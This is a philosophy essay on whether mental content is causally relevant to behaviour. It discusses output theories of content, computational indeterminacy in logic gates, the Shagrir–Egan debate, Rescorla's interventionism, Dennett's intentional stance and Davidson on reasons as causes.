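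These examples challenge the assumption that only intrinsic properties can have effects, but they don't yet show that wide content has a causal role. The woman and her twin live in the same kind of space, and their molecules have the same handedness. For Figdor's proposal to help, the structure of their brains would have to differ because one woman lives with water and the other with XYZ. Figdor replied that nobody can prove in advance that the grammar of mental symbols depends on their physical structure either, so scientists have to investigate both questions. So far, she has shown only that the everyday claim might be true. It could stand without revision if scientists found that contents depend on structures of this kind.

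### Whether a state's effects can give it its content

Bernache's main argument applies to any theory on which a state gets its content from its effects, which he calls an output theory. On an input theory, such as Fodor's later one, a symbol means "cow" because of how cows cause it. Ruth Millikan's is an output theory, on which a state's content depends on how other parts of the system use it to do what they evolved or learned to do. On a theory like hers, the woman's belief is about rain because states like it have helped people cope with rain.

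The argument has three steps:

1. On an output theory, an internal state has its content because of the causal role it plays.
2. The causal role therefore explains the content.
3. So the content can't explain why the state plays that role.

Bernache concludes that on these theories, content is a by-product of the processes that produce behaviour. He accepts that the states may really have contents, but denies that having them makes any difference.

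Bernache applies the argument to Nicholas Shea's theory, in which contents depend on what Shea calls task functions. These are outcomes, such as reaching an object or recognising a face, that a system can achieve in varied circumstances and that evolution or learning has preserved because they were useful. Internal states also have to correlate with things in the world or share their structure, but such relations are too common to determine a content by themselves, so which ones matter depends on the system's success at its task. Bernache objects that the processes that perform the task must then already be operating before the states have any content.

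Robert Cummins and his colleagues had raised a related problem. A neural network can learn to use patterns of activity that it did not use before, and its trainers count its early responses as errors. Cummins and his colleagues inferred that the patterns already had contents, since otherwise there would have been nothing for the network to get wrong. Bernache objected that the trainers decide beforehand what the network is supposed to do, which is enough to make a response an error.

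Bernache's argument also threatens Dretske's account, because C gets the function of indicating the light only by coming to control the paw. Ludwig made this point about the order of events. O'Brien's account is partly vulnerable too, because he uses what the thermostat does to determine what its strip represents.

Input theories avoid the argument, but Bernache thinks they face another problem. If a state's causes alone determine that it is about rain, we still need to explain why its effects suit a belief about rain. Fodor met this difficulty when he tried to make content and syntax correspond.

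Defenders of output theories can reply that the effects that gave a state its content may differ from the effects we want to explain. Suppose the woman's belief is about rain because states like it made her take shelter and carry umbrellas when she was younger. This morning, for the first time, she closes a skylight because she believes it is raining. Closing skylights played no part in giving the belief its content, so using that content to explain why she closed the skylight is not circular.

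Bernache could answer that the connections in her brain would have made her close the skylight whatever her belief was about. This is the general objection that a mechanism leaves content with no causal role, and it applies to input theories as well. His argument succeeds against anyone who uses content to explain the same effects that determine it, but it does not show that content is irrelevant to everything a person later does.

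## Whether a computation can be specified without its content

Unless we can describe what the woman's brain does without knowing what its states mean, we can't say that it would have made her close the skylight whatever her belief was about. Fodor and Stich both thought that a computational description would make this possible, because it mentions only syntax. But if nobody can specify which computation a brain performs without mentioning what its states represent, content is already part of the description of the mechanism.

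### One gate with two truth tables

Engineers build digital computers out of logic gates, small circuits whose output voltage depends on their input voltages. One such gate has two inputs, and its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. To say which logical function it computes, we have to decide which voltage stands for 1 ("true") and which for 0 ("false").

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high counts as 1 | If high counts as 0 |
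|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third and fourth columns describe the same circuit. The third is the truth table for AND, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the fourth is the truth table for OR, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1.

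A gate like this might connect the woman's senses to her beliefs. One input is high when she hears drumming, and the other is high when she sees drops on the glass. A high output makes her believe it is raining, and a low output makes her believe it is dry. We can say that she concludes it is raining only if her ears and eyes both indicate rain. We can equally say that she concludes it is dry if either indicates dry weather. Both descriptions predict the same beliefs, although the first uses AND and the second uses OR.

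Philosophers call this computational indeterminacy. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, argue that, except in special cases, a system's dynamics do not determine which function it computes. They advise care in claiming that a group of neurons computes a particular function. The problem is harder to dismiss than the claim that a wall runs a word processor, because both descriptions of the gate are correct for every possible input. Chalmers's requirement that a mapping also cover what would have happened under other conditions therefore rules out neither description.

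Two 2026 papers, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* and *From Maps to Metabolism*, draw opposite conclusions from such cases. *From Maps to Metabolism* concludes that what a system computes always depends on a mapping that an observer applies to it. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, only the labels depend on observers. However people interpret an activation inside a neural network, it will affect later activations and actions in the same way. This is surely right about causal structure, but it leaves open whether causal structure is enough for something to compute AND.

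Indeterminacy can also arise when everyone agrees that the higher voltage counts as 1. Shagrir (2001), in *Content, computation and externalism*, described a gate with three ranges of voltage. Its output is above 5 volts if both inputs are, below 2.5 if both inputs are, and in between otherwise. The gate computes AND if only voltages above 5 count as 1, and OR if all voltages above 2.5 do.

The choice of grouping matters more when the gate is part of a larger device. Shagrir paired it with a second gate that, on the first grouping, gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. On that grouping, the two gates together add one-digit binary numbers. The AND gate supplies the left digit of the sum and the second gate supplies the right, so 1 and 1 give 10. On the second grouping, both gates compute OR, so the output is 11 unless both inputs are 0, and the device is not an adder.

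### Shagrir's semantic view

Shagrir used such devices to argue that content helps to determine what a brain computes. His argument has four steps:

1. A cognitive system may implement several syntactic structures at once.
2. Its computational structure is only one of these, namely the one that underlies the task it is performing.
3. So something besides implementation has to determine which structure that is.
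4. Certain aspects of the content of the system's states determine it.

One objection to the second step is that the device has a single, deeper structure, the one with three ranges, from which the other two follow. Shagrir replied that this would classify computers wrongly. If two shopkeepers each use a device to add, and only one of the devices has a middle range, the devices are computationally equivalent as adders even though their deepest structures differ. He also pointed out that a second structure might lie in another property of the same gates, such as their temperature, in which case there may be no deeper structure that yields both.

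He thought that psychologists classify brains in the same way. Suppose part of Mary's visual system uses the difference between the images in her two eyes to compute how far away things are. Paul's visual system does this too, but one of Mary's neurons happens to have a third range of activity, so her brain also implements a structure that his does not. No vision scientist would conclude that Mary and Paul see depth by different computations.

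Shagrir borrowed an imaginary case from the philosopher Martin Davies, in which creatures have an organ physically identical to Mary's depth detector but use it to detect a property of sounds. Shagrir argued that if different syntactic structures underlie the visual and auditory tasks, scientists would describe the two organs as performing different computations. He had to assume that the structures could differ, because the example does not show this.

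On Shagrir's account, a computational description of Mary's depth detector mentions only syntax, but what her visual states represent determines which syntax it mentions. He rejected Tyler Burge's earlier argument that contents themselves, such as being green, belong in computational descriptions.

The fourth step is the least secure. The example of the shopkeepers makes it plausible that a device's task selects one of its structures, but we may be able to specify the task without saying what any of the device's states represents.

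### Whether function can make the choice

Gualtiero Piccinini and other defenders of a mechanistic view hold that computations depend on how a mechanism works and what it is for. Some of them deny that the choice of labels is part of computational theory. Calling high voltage 0 instead of 1 does not change what a gate can do, so on this view the gate in the table performs one computation, which we can write in two ways.

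Relabelling doesn't account for the gate with three voltage ranges, but the gate's place in a larger mechanism may determine what it computes. If its output runs to a motor that starts only above 5 volts, the difference between low and middle voltages doesn't affect the motor. We then have a good reason that doesn't depend on content to say that the gate works as an AND gate.

Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, objects that the same indeterminacy can affect the entire system. Suppose the motor turns a robot's arm a long way at high voltage, a short way at medium voltage and hardly at all at low voltage. Whether the gate computes AND or OR then depends on whether a short turn counts as a movement, which the wiring doesn't determine.

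Shagrir notes that Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2025) therefore look beyond the system to its environment. For example, an imaginary plankton with two light detectors swims upwards if both register bright light, drifts if both register darkness, and otherwise swims sideways. If this behaviour evolved because it brought the plankton to food near the surface, only swimming upwards serves that function, and the circuit computes AND. If it evolved because it kept the plankton away from competitors, swimming in any direction serves the function, and the circuit computes OR. This account doesn't require the detectors to represent anything, since an organ such as the heart can have a function without representing.

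This answer has a drawback that Dretske's theory also had, since a physical duplicate of the plankton with a different history might compute something else, or nothing. But Shagrir can hardly object, because he also thinks that physically identical organs can compute different things. His *In Defense of the Semantic View of Computation* (2020) argues instead that content accounts for the relevant external facts better than the non-semantic alternatives do. The plankton example suggests otherwise for simple creatures, because the facts about food and competitors are enough, without content, to determine which computation they perform.

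The semantic view may also be circular. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) observes that, on many theories, an internal state gets its content from its causal role in a working system, so its content depends on which algorithm the system implements. If that is right, content can't also determine the algorithm. Shagrir said his argument would work with any familiar theory of content, but it seems to fit input theories much better than output theories.

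### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan thinks that we can specify a computation completely without saying what its states represent in the world. On her view, a computational theory groups physical states into vehicles and specifies a mathematical function by mapping those vehicles to mathematical values such as numbers. She accepts that the vehicles have mathematical content. But in *Computational models*, Egan (2010) calls the cognitive content that we ascribe to them, such as distance or rain, a gloss on the computational description.

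Suppose an animal finds its way home using a circuit that computes an integral, roughly a running total of the circuit's inputs. If the inputs correspond to the animal's speed, the total corresponds to how far it has gone. The same circuit in a water meter could turn a rate of flow into a volume. A theory that identifies the circuit's vehicles and the function it computes explains what the circuit does in both places. We call the total a "distance" in the animal because we want to know how the animal gets home.

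On this view, we don't need a causal or evolutionary theory of content such as Fodor's or Millikan's. Egan discusses this kind of project in *How to Think about Mental Content*. In her 2025 book, which Chirimuuta quotes in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Egan says that computational theories explain how a person's activity is directed at relevant parts of the world. Only the gloss adds a determinate content and correctness conditions. So the neural computations of the woman in the hall explain how her behaviour comes to fit the weather, and "she believed that it was raining" describes those computations in a way that connects with our interests.

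*Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) replies that content has an explanatory role in some areas of neuroscience. It accepts Egan's test, that explanatory content must be essential to the theory and naturalistic, and presents a case study that it argues meets both conditions. One such case would refute the claim that content is always just a gloss, but not the claim that it often is.

### The robot arm

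In a Brains blog commentary on Egan's book, Shagrir argued that she can't keep mathematical content in the theory while leaving cognitive content out. He imagined connecting a single gate to a robot arm in two ways. His gate is the mirror image of the one in the table, but the example works the same way with either.

In the first arrangement, contact on the left or right side of the robot's gripping surface produces a high voltage at the corresponding input, and a high output moves the arm. The arm then moves only if the robot is touching something on both sides. We would explain this by saying that the gate computes AND. In the second arrangement, contact produces a low voltage, and a low output moves the arm. Contact on either side is then enough to move the arm, and we would say that the gate computes OR. The gate is the same in both arrangements, so something outside it must make the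 difference. Shagrir thinks the difference is in what the voltages represent. He adds that if computational theory can't distinguish AND from OR, then mathematical content is a gloss too.

Egan answered in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference lies in the voltages the gate receives. The gate's internal organisation determines how it responds to each voltage. The outside world affects which voltage it receives, but this is a causal fact, not a semantic one. She argues that specifying what the gate does at each voltage fully determines its computational description. What a voltage represents explains neither the movement nor which computation the gate performs, though the causal facts may make it natural to say that the voltage represents contact.

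Egan is right about the movement, because anyone who knows the gate, the sensors and the motor can predict what each arm will do. Her claim about the computation is harder to accept, because we can relabel the whole robot as well as the gate. "The first arm moves only if there is contact on both sides" states the same fact as "the first arm stays still if contact is missing on either side", but the second version uses OR instead of AND. We prefer the first version because we care more about contact and movement than about their absence.

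She could concede that "AND" and "OR" are only convenient names for a causal organisation that exists anyway. This would preserve the reality of the vehicles, but it would leave less for the mathematical function to explain and bring her close to the mechanists who exclude such labels from computational theory. It wouldn't help Shagrir much either, because if the two descriptions state the same fact, there is no further fact for content to determine.

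### Rescorla's reply to the formal picture

Michael Rescorla traces the doubt that content has a causal role to the claim that computation responds only to syntax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* lists several versions of this claim: computation is "sensitive" only to syntax, has "access" only to syntax, or proceeds "in virtue of" syntax. It is not clear that these all mean the same thing. In *Bayesian Models*, an interview with 3:16 AM, Rescorla calls the claim an "ungrounded philosophical dogma" and argues that accepting it leaves very little room to deny that content is causally irrelevant.

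Rescorla (2012), in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, defends the alternative with an interventionist theory of causal relevance. He distinguishes systems whose states have a meaning only because people assign one from systems that help to generate their own meanings. A desktop computer is of the first sort, like the card machine, so what its symbols mean is irrelevant to what it does next. A person is of the second sort, with help from evolution and from past dealings with the world. For a person who wants water, the argument runs as follows:

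1. A property is causally relevant to an outcome if intervening on the property is a way of changing the outcome.
2. To change someone's desire for water into a desire for orange juice, we have to change the mental representation involved.
3. With a different representation, the person will do something different, such as going to the fridge instead of the sink.
4. So the content of the desire is causally relevant to what the person does.

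Rescorla also gives the example of vision scientists, who explain several illusions by supposing that the visual system assigns a high prior probability to objects moving slowly. Manipulating this probability changes how fast things look. Rescorla regards this as a good causal explanation, although it cites what the visual system represents and leaves out the neural details.

A defender of the formal picture will say that a new symbol sent the person to the fridge, and that its meaning merely changed at the same time. If a symbol's form and meaning are separate causes, the experiment does not show that meaning had the effect, just as a barometer reading that changes before a storm does not show that the barometer caused it. Rescorla answers by rejecting a second assumption, that computations operate on items that have a syntax before they have a meaning. The textbook definition of a Turing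 machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has it operate on symbols but does not specify what makes a symbol the symbol it is. He proposes that many mental symbols are "semantically permeated", meaning that a symbol may be the one it is partly because it represents water. There would then be no purely formal symbol that could be the cause instead of the content.

This removes one rival cause, but the neurons are still another. It also doesn't mean that every change in content changes behaviour. If the woman had been moved to Twin Earth as a baby, she would have beliefs about XYZ instead of water but the same habits with umbrellas. Rescorla can reply that only some interventions on content need to change her behaviour, such as telling her about the hose.

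Gómez Sánchez (2024), in *Does matter mind content?*, describes a popular general strategy of starting with a counterfactual condition that is sufficient for causal relevance, then showing that wide contents meet it. Such an argument depends on the condition really being sufficient, and dormitivity, the power to cause sleep, meets the simpler conditions. Rescorla's example is still better than dormitivity, because a desire for orange juice isn't defined as whatever makes people go to the fridge.

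### From indeterminacy to causal relevance

Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, defend the relevance of content without rejecting the claim that Rescorla calls a dogma. Their target is what they call the sensitivity argument, which infers that content is causally irrelevant to behaviour because computations are not sensitive to it. They accept that computation may be insensitive to content, but deny that the conclusion follows. In their view, the inference overlooks indeterminacy: a single physical state can realise several formal structures. Shagrir's earlier work suggests how to get from there to the relevance of content:

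1. The physical states of a brain realise several formal structures at once.
2. The content of those states determines which structure is the computation that explains a given piece of behaviour.
3. Whatever determines which computation explains the behaviour is causally relevant to the behaviour.
4. Therefore, content is causally relevant, even though no step of the computation responds to it.

On this reasoning, content helps determine which computation is being performed. The sensitivity argument leaves out this role because it concerns only whether content affects the steps of a computation we have already identified.

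The third premise is doubtful, because something can determine which description applies to an event without causing anything. For example, whether a train journey to Lyon counts as a business trip depends on the traveller's purpose. Her purpose may also have caused her to board the train, but we would need separate evidence for that.

The robot arm shows what separate evidence is needed. Suppose we change what the voltages represent but leave the sensors, the gate and the motor alone. If Shagrir is right, the gate may now perform a different computation, but the arm will move exactly as before. By List and Menzies's test, the content made no difference to the movement. If we instead change what the voltages represent by rewiring the sensors and the motor, as in the second arrangement, the arm behaves differently. Someone could then argue, as Rescorla does about people, that changing the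 content was a way of changing the behaviour. But that argument doesn't depend on the gate's function being indeterminate.

Harbecke and Shagrir stay neutral on how higher-level causes are related to physical ones, so they need not claim that content moves an arm through a particular angle. They could say that content is relevant to an effect described at a higher level, such as Mary's judging that a cup is within reach. Two physically identical organs might produce the same neural activity in Mary and in a creature that uses its organ for hearing, but the result would be a judgement about distance only in Mary. What her visual states represent certainly belongs in an explanation of this difference. But it may belong there because a judgement about distance is, by definition, a state with that content, and Fodor's second test was meant to exclude connections of this kind. To show that content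 has an effect of its own, Harbecke and Shagrir would need a case in which it also makes a difference to whether Mary reaches for the cup.

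## What is gained and lost by citing content instead of mechanism

A woman takes hold of her umbrella. Her husband says she did this because she believed it was raining and wanted to stay dry. A neuroscientist explains it by tracing the effects of a vibrating window pane through her ear and brain to the muscles of her hand. Both explanations may be correct, but each answers some questions that the other leaves open.

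An explanation can leave out a great deal and still cite a cause. "A stone broke the window" omits nearly everything a physicist knows about glass, but it correctly identifies the stone as a cause. Adding information also doesn't always add a cause. If we learn that the umbrella was a wedding present, we know more about what the woman took, but not about what made her take it. When we compare the two explanations, we therefore have to separate what each leaves out from whether it cites a cause.

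### The pattern that the Martians miss

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, which he called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance towards an alarm clock predicts its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the clock will work as its makers intended, so they only need to know when the alarm is set for, not whether there are brass wheels or silicon chips inside. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires. For example, when a woman hears rain on the window, we assume that she believes it is raining and, like most people, wants to keep dry, so we expect her to take her umbrella.

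The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised the worry that such predictions only reflect our ignorance. He imagined Martians who know enough physics to predict everything we do from the movements of particles. They would no more need to ascribe beliefs to us than an engineer needs to ascribe them to a thermostat. Whether we have beliefs would then seem to depend on the observer.

Dennett answered that the Martians would miss something real. Suppose they predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move and his vocal cords vibrate as he telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors. Countless other movements, including other people's, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett compared this to an engine that runs equally well with various kinds of spark plug. Someone who doesn't realise that the plugs are interchangeable has not understood the engine.

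The Martians can likewise predict the path of the woman's fingers. But unless they see her as having beliefs, they won't see what this movement has in common with her husband's reaching for his own umbrella, or with what she would have done with her left hand if her right had been holding a cup of coffee.

Dennett also imagined a contest between a Martian and a human who both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. She learns that someone is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will slow at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian, because the human needed none of these details.

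*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* prefers to defend the intentional stance on the ground that talk of thoughts and wants groups together behaviour that a chemical explanation would leave unconnected, such as all the times an animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. A weaker defence is that we often don't know the chemistry of what people do, but this would give the Martians, who know all the chemistry, no reason to adopt the stance.

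This grouping adds one kind of causal information. The Martians could calculate what the woman would do in any brain state but would not know which differences between those states matter to whether she takes the umbrella. Dennett wrote that at some points in social life, what people do depends on whether they believe a certain thing and not on the many other ways they differ. List and Menzies would say that the belief makes the difference, just as having more than ten people on board makes the difference when the lift stops.

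Dennett's theory makes it hard to claim more than this. He held that a true believer is simply a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance. If the woman's belief consists in a pattern of behaviour that includes taking the umbrella, it can hardly be a separate cause of her taking it. Dennett thought that only a system with a complex internal organisation could display such a pattern, but then the organisation seems to cause the behaviour. Citing the belief would be rather like citing dormitivity to explain why a drug causes sleep, though far more informative.

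### Reasons that justify and reasons that cause

The Martians can predict that the woman's hand will close, but her husband's explanation also shows that taking the umbrella was reasonable, given what she believed and wanted. The Martians' prediction is like our prediction that someone with pepper up his nose will sneeze, which doesn't make sneezing a sensible thing to do.

Psychologists use standards of rationality too. Rescorla said in an interview with 3:16 AM that researchers in Bayesian psychology, which models how people and their perceptual systems weigh probabilities, begin by asking how an ideal reasoner should proceed, and use the answer to develop a theory of what people actually do. But the fact that a belief and a desire justify an act does not cause the act. Believing that it is raining and wanting to stay dry would justify someone's taking an umbrella even if she stayed in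 bed.

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers before 1963 were convinced that reasons could not be causes. In their view, even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that one might instead say that giving a reason redescribes the act, puts it in context or places it in a pattern. Tanney (2009) defends a view of this kind in *Reasons as non-causal, context-placing explanations*. This view fits some cases well. For example, someone puzzled by a woman waving her arms in a field may stop being puzzled when he hears that she is guiding a helicopter down, although nobody has told him what made her arms move.

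Davidson agreed that reasons do all this, but argued that it isn't enough. Two desires can each justify an act and place it in a familiar pattern even though the agent acted because of only one of them, as in the case of the colleague's umbrella. Davidson thought that if we counted this "because" as part of justification, justification would be "as dark as the notion of reason" until somebody explained the "because". According to Fritts's *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, those who reject causes face the challenge of connecting a person's reasons with what she actually does, as well as with what she ought to do.

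Opponents of the view that reasons are causes argued that a cause and its effect must be two events, whereas giving a reason only redescribes one event. Davidson replied that we can describe one event by mentioning another, as when we call a patient's pain the event that the dentist's drilling caused, even though the pain is not the drilling. Opponents also argued, as Malcolm did, that wanting and acting are linked by meaning, while causes and effects are not. Davidson answered that how we describe two events affects what follows from the meanings of our words, but not whether one event caused the other. For example, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but the event it refers to still caused the fire.

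Davidson's position is stronger, and it implies that the husband's explanation contains two claims. The first is that the woman's belief and desire justify taking the umbrella, which concerns only their contents. The second is that they caused her to take it.

Even both claims together are not always enough. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire favour letting go, and they cause it, but he doesn't let go intentionally. Similarly, the prospect of arriving soaked at an interview might fluster the woman so badly that she stumbles and clutches the umbrella to steady herself. Davidson's theory therefore has to require that the belief and desire cause the act in the right way. One proposal is that the agent must keep guiding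 the movement while it happens. Whether or not this is right, the requirement concerns how her belief leads her hand to move, a process that her husband's explanation presupposes and a mechanistic one describes.

### Mistakes, successes and actions

A nerve cell's firing is neither true nor false. A scientist who described only what happened from the woman's ear onwards could not say whether she had mistaken a neighbour's hose for rain. Rescorla pointed out that even the idea of a perceptual illusion presupposes a state that can be accurate or inaccurate.

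Whether her belief is true affects how things turn out, but not whether she picks up the umbrella.

| Weather | What she believes | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raining | It is raining | Takes the umbrella | She stays dry |
| Raining | It is dry | Leaves the umbrella | She gets wet |
| Dry | It is raining | Takes the umbrella | She carries it for nothing |
| Dry | It is dry | Leaves the umbrella | She has her hands free |

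Her action depends only on the second column, while the result depends on the first two. We could explain why she stayed dry today without mentioning truth, by saying that it rained and she had an umbrella. But this would explain equally well why a man who carries an umbrella every day stayed dry. His umbrella suited the weather by luck, whereas she would have left hers at home if it had been dry. Her true beliefs explain why her actions fit the weather over many mornings. This is causal information, because it concerns how her beliefs depend on the weather and how her behaviour depends on her beliefs. Truth is not a further cause, because it consists in the belief matching the weather, and the belief and the weather are already among the causes.

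Psychologists often want to explain why people get a task right, as well as why they move as they do. *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and then, after a delay, a single number. They pulled one lever if the number had been on the list and another if it had not. They were usually right, and Rumana argues that this accuracy is what needs explaining. A complete account of the nerves and muscles would explain why someone's hand pulled the left lever, but not why the left lever was correct, because that depended on Sternberg's instructions. If he had swapped the levers' meanings, the same pull would have been a mistake.

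On Rumana's view, the experimental situation causes the person's response, and whether that response is correct also depends on the situation, but not causally. Explaining the person's success means showing how the situation causes them to give the answer that is correct in that situation. Some philosophers would try to reduce correctness to what a mechanism does or evolved to do, and Rumana accepts that they might be right. If they are, a sufficiently broad description of the mechanism would also account for success.

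Citing content also lets us describe the woman as acting and not merely moving. In one of Davidson's examples, a man turns on a light and so alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. He turns on the light intentionally but doesn't alert the burglar intentionally, because of what he wanted and knew. The woman might likewise wake the dog as she pulls her umbrella from the stand. We couldn't tell from a record of her muscle movements that she meant to take the umbrella and not to wake the dog.

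When we describe an action as intentional, we say something about its causes, but we don't add another cause. Similarly, when we call a dent in the sand a footprint, we say that a foot made it, but the fact that it is a footprint didn't help make it. If Davidson is right, saying that the woman took the umbrella intentionally already implies that a belief and a desire led her to take it.

### How, when and where

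The husband's main omission is how her belief led to the movement. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they are "productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one neuron signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second neuron and change its voltage. The neurons have to be close together, and the steps must happen in the right order, each at the right rate and for the right length of time. If scientists can't say what happens between two steps, their explanation is incomplete.

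Bechtel and Abrahamsen observe in *Explanation* that biologists tend to explain why something happens by explaining how. In their example, a cell produces three molecules of ATP, its energy store, for each oxygen molecule it consumes. Biologists would not accept a law stating this ratio as an explanation of it. They explain the ratio by showing that the main process that forms ATP occurs three times in the sequence of reactions that ends with the formation of water. Someone with the same interests would still want an explanation of the regularity that people who believe that it is raining and want to stay dry take umbrellas.

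The husband's explanation also leaves out timing. It gives us no reason to expect the woman's hand to close at five past eight rather than two seconds later. A reader's comment on *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, makes a similar point about computational explanations. We can work out how quickly the number of steps in a computation grows with the size of the problem without knowing what carries out the steps, but to predict how long a person will take, we need to know how long each step takes in a brain.

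He also does not identify which part of her brain or body someone would have to alter to change what she does. But he does know that he could change it by telling her about the hose. This knowledge is often more useful, since anyone can talk to her but few people could alter the right neurons.

Her belief could still be a cause despite these omissions. Rescorla notes that we can explain the pressure of a gas by citing its temperature without saying how heating raises the pressure. The husband's explanation leaves out how, when and where her belief had its effect, but a neuroscientist could add those details without contradicting anything he said.

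### Several beliefs that fit the same behaviour

The husband may also have cited the wrong belief or desire. His wife may have taken the umbrella because she thinks it is sunny and wants some shade, or because she thinks it is dry and wants something to lean on. Almost any belief will fit a single act if we are free to choose the desire that goes with it.

Dennett illustrated this with the lectern in the room where he was speaking. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. But we chose the belief and desire to fit what we already knew the lectern would do, so attributing them doesn't help us predict anything new.

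People do so many things that few interpretations of their beliefs and desires fit them all. If the woman carried her umbrella for shade, she would leave it behind on wet, dark mornings. Dennett made a similar point with a thermostat. Its states could be about the temperature of a room, but the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagined giving it an eye to recognise shivering people, an ear so that it could learn how cold it was, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It could also buy its own fuel. With each addition, fewer interpretations of its states would fit, until in practice only one was left.

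Dennett admitted that two interpretations of a person might still tie for best. He thought this hardly ever matters with human beings, except in cases such as self-deception, where people seem to believe contradictory things. In those cases he denied that there is any fact about exactly what the person believes. A stronger realist would say there is a fact, and that we may have to look inside the head to find it.

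Looking inside the brain can help if it has a separate state for each desire. But a neuroscientist would first have to learn which state corresponds to which desire, partly by observing what the woman did and said on other occasions. The mechanism therefore provides more evidence about her beliefs and desires, but we would still have to interpret what she does and says.

This difficulty is more serious for content than missing details about how or when. If the husband has merely picked the wrong desire, he has cited the wrong cause. But if two interpretations fit everything the woman does or would do, and nothing else about her favours either, it is hard to see how one content rather than the other could have made her act. Content then has no definite causal role, though whatever state moved her hand still has one.

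### Whether a psychological explanation is a sketch

Piccinini and the philosopher Carl Craver argued in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011) that many psychological explanations are unfinished mechanistic ones. These explanations are functional analyses, which explain a complex capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones. The woman can keep herself dry, for example, because she can detect rain, remember what she wants, choose a suitable means and carry out her choice. Piccinini and Craver called such an analysis a sketch of a mechanism because it leaves out some of the structures involved. When scientists fill these in, it becomes a full mechanistic explanation.

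Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, distinguishes three claims about functional analysis and mechanistic explanation: that the two belong together, that the first is a type of the second, and that a functional analysis is unsatisfactory as it stands. The third matters most for beliefs, because it would make "she believed that it was raining" a placeholder for a better explanation.

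Piccinini and Craver worried that an analysis with no connection to a system's parts might describe only how the system could work, rather than how it does. Suppose one psychologist thinks the woman checks the weather and then looks for her umbrella, and another thinks she looks for the umbrella first and then decides whether to take it. Both could predict whether she leaves with it. If at most one of them is right, some fact about her must rule out at least one of the accounts.

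Weiskopf (2020), in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, agrees that a good model has to capture the system's real causal structure, but denies that it has to describe the location and shape of the parts. He discusses Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, in which people hold words in a short-term store for sounds and refresh them by silent rehearsal. People find it harder to recall "man, cat, map, cab, can" than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen" because the first list's words sound alike. Similarity of meaning has no such effect. If people have to keep repeating a word aloud, their recall drops sharply. Written words that sound alike are then no harder to recall than others, as the model predicts, because people can no longer turn them into sounds. Psychologists found this by changing the lists and the tasks, without relying on where in the brain the store is.

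Weiskopf borrows the idea of a control variable from the philosopher John Campbell. A control variable is something we can systematically change to make large and specific differences to an outcome, like a dial on a control panel. The woman's belief about the weather seems to be one. If we convince her that it is dry, she leaves her umbrella at home, and if we convince her that it is snowing, she looks for her boots.

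In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2020), Weiskopf adds that we can test an analysis of a capacity into simpler ones even if it mentions no parts. Someone who says that a child divides by copying and multiplying needs separate evidence that the child can copy and multiply. The same kind of test could decide between the two psychologists. If the woman's umbrella is always in the same place, they could move it on a dry day and see whether she starts to look for it.

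A psychological distinction can constrain the mechanism only loosely, as beliefs and desires show. The brain might store them separately, or store them together and mark each one as a belief or a desire. Piccinini and Craver discussed these possibilities as a case where mechanism and function constrain each other. Weiskopf draws the opposite conclusion, because the distinction between believing and wanting would be the same either way. This argument is persuasive when we're explaining why someone takes an umbrella. It would be less persuasive if an injury removed all of someone's desires but spared her beliefs, because separate stores would make that much easier to understand.

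Weiskopf also distinguishes two ways of adding to an explanation. The husband could say how sure his wife was that it was raining, and that she knew where the umbrella was. This would make his explanation more complete without mentioning neurons. A neuroscientist who explains how her brain realises the belief answers a further question. If the husband's explanation were incomplete until someone had answered that question, the neuroscientist's would be incomplete until someone had explained the neurons, and so on down to fundamental physics. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, who are themselves mechanists, likewise hold that lower-level explanations account for different phenomena and do not replace higher-level ones.

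Mechanists can reply that a component need not be confined to one place. Piccinini and Craver allow that a component might be so spread out that nobody could describe its structure neatly. Weiskopf objects that if such things count as components, nearly every complex system counts as a mechanism, and we learn little from the claim that psychological explanations are mechanistic.

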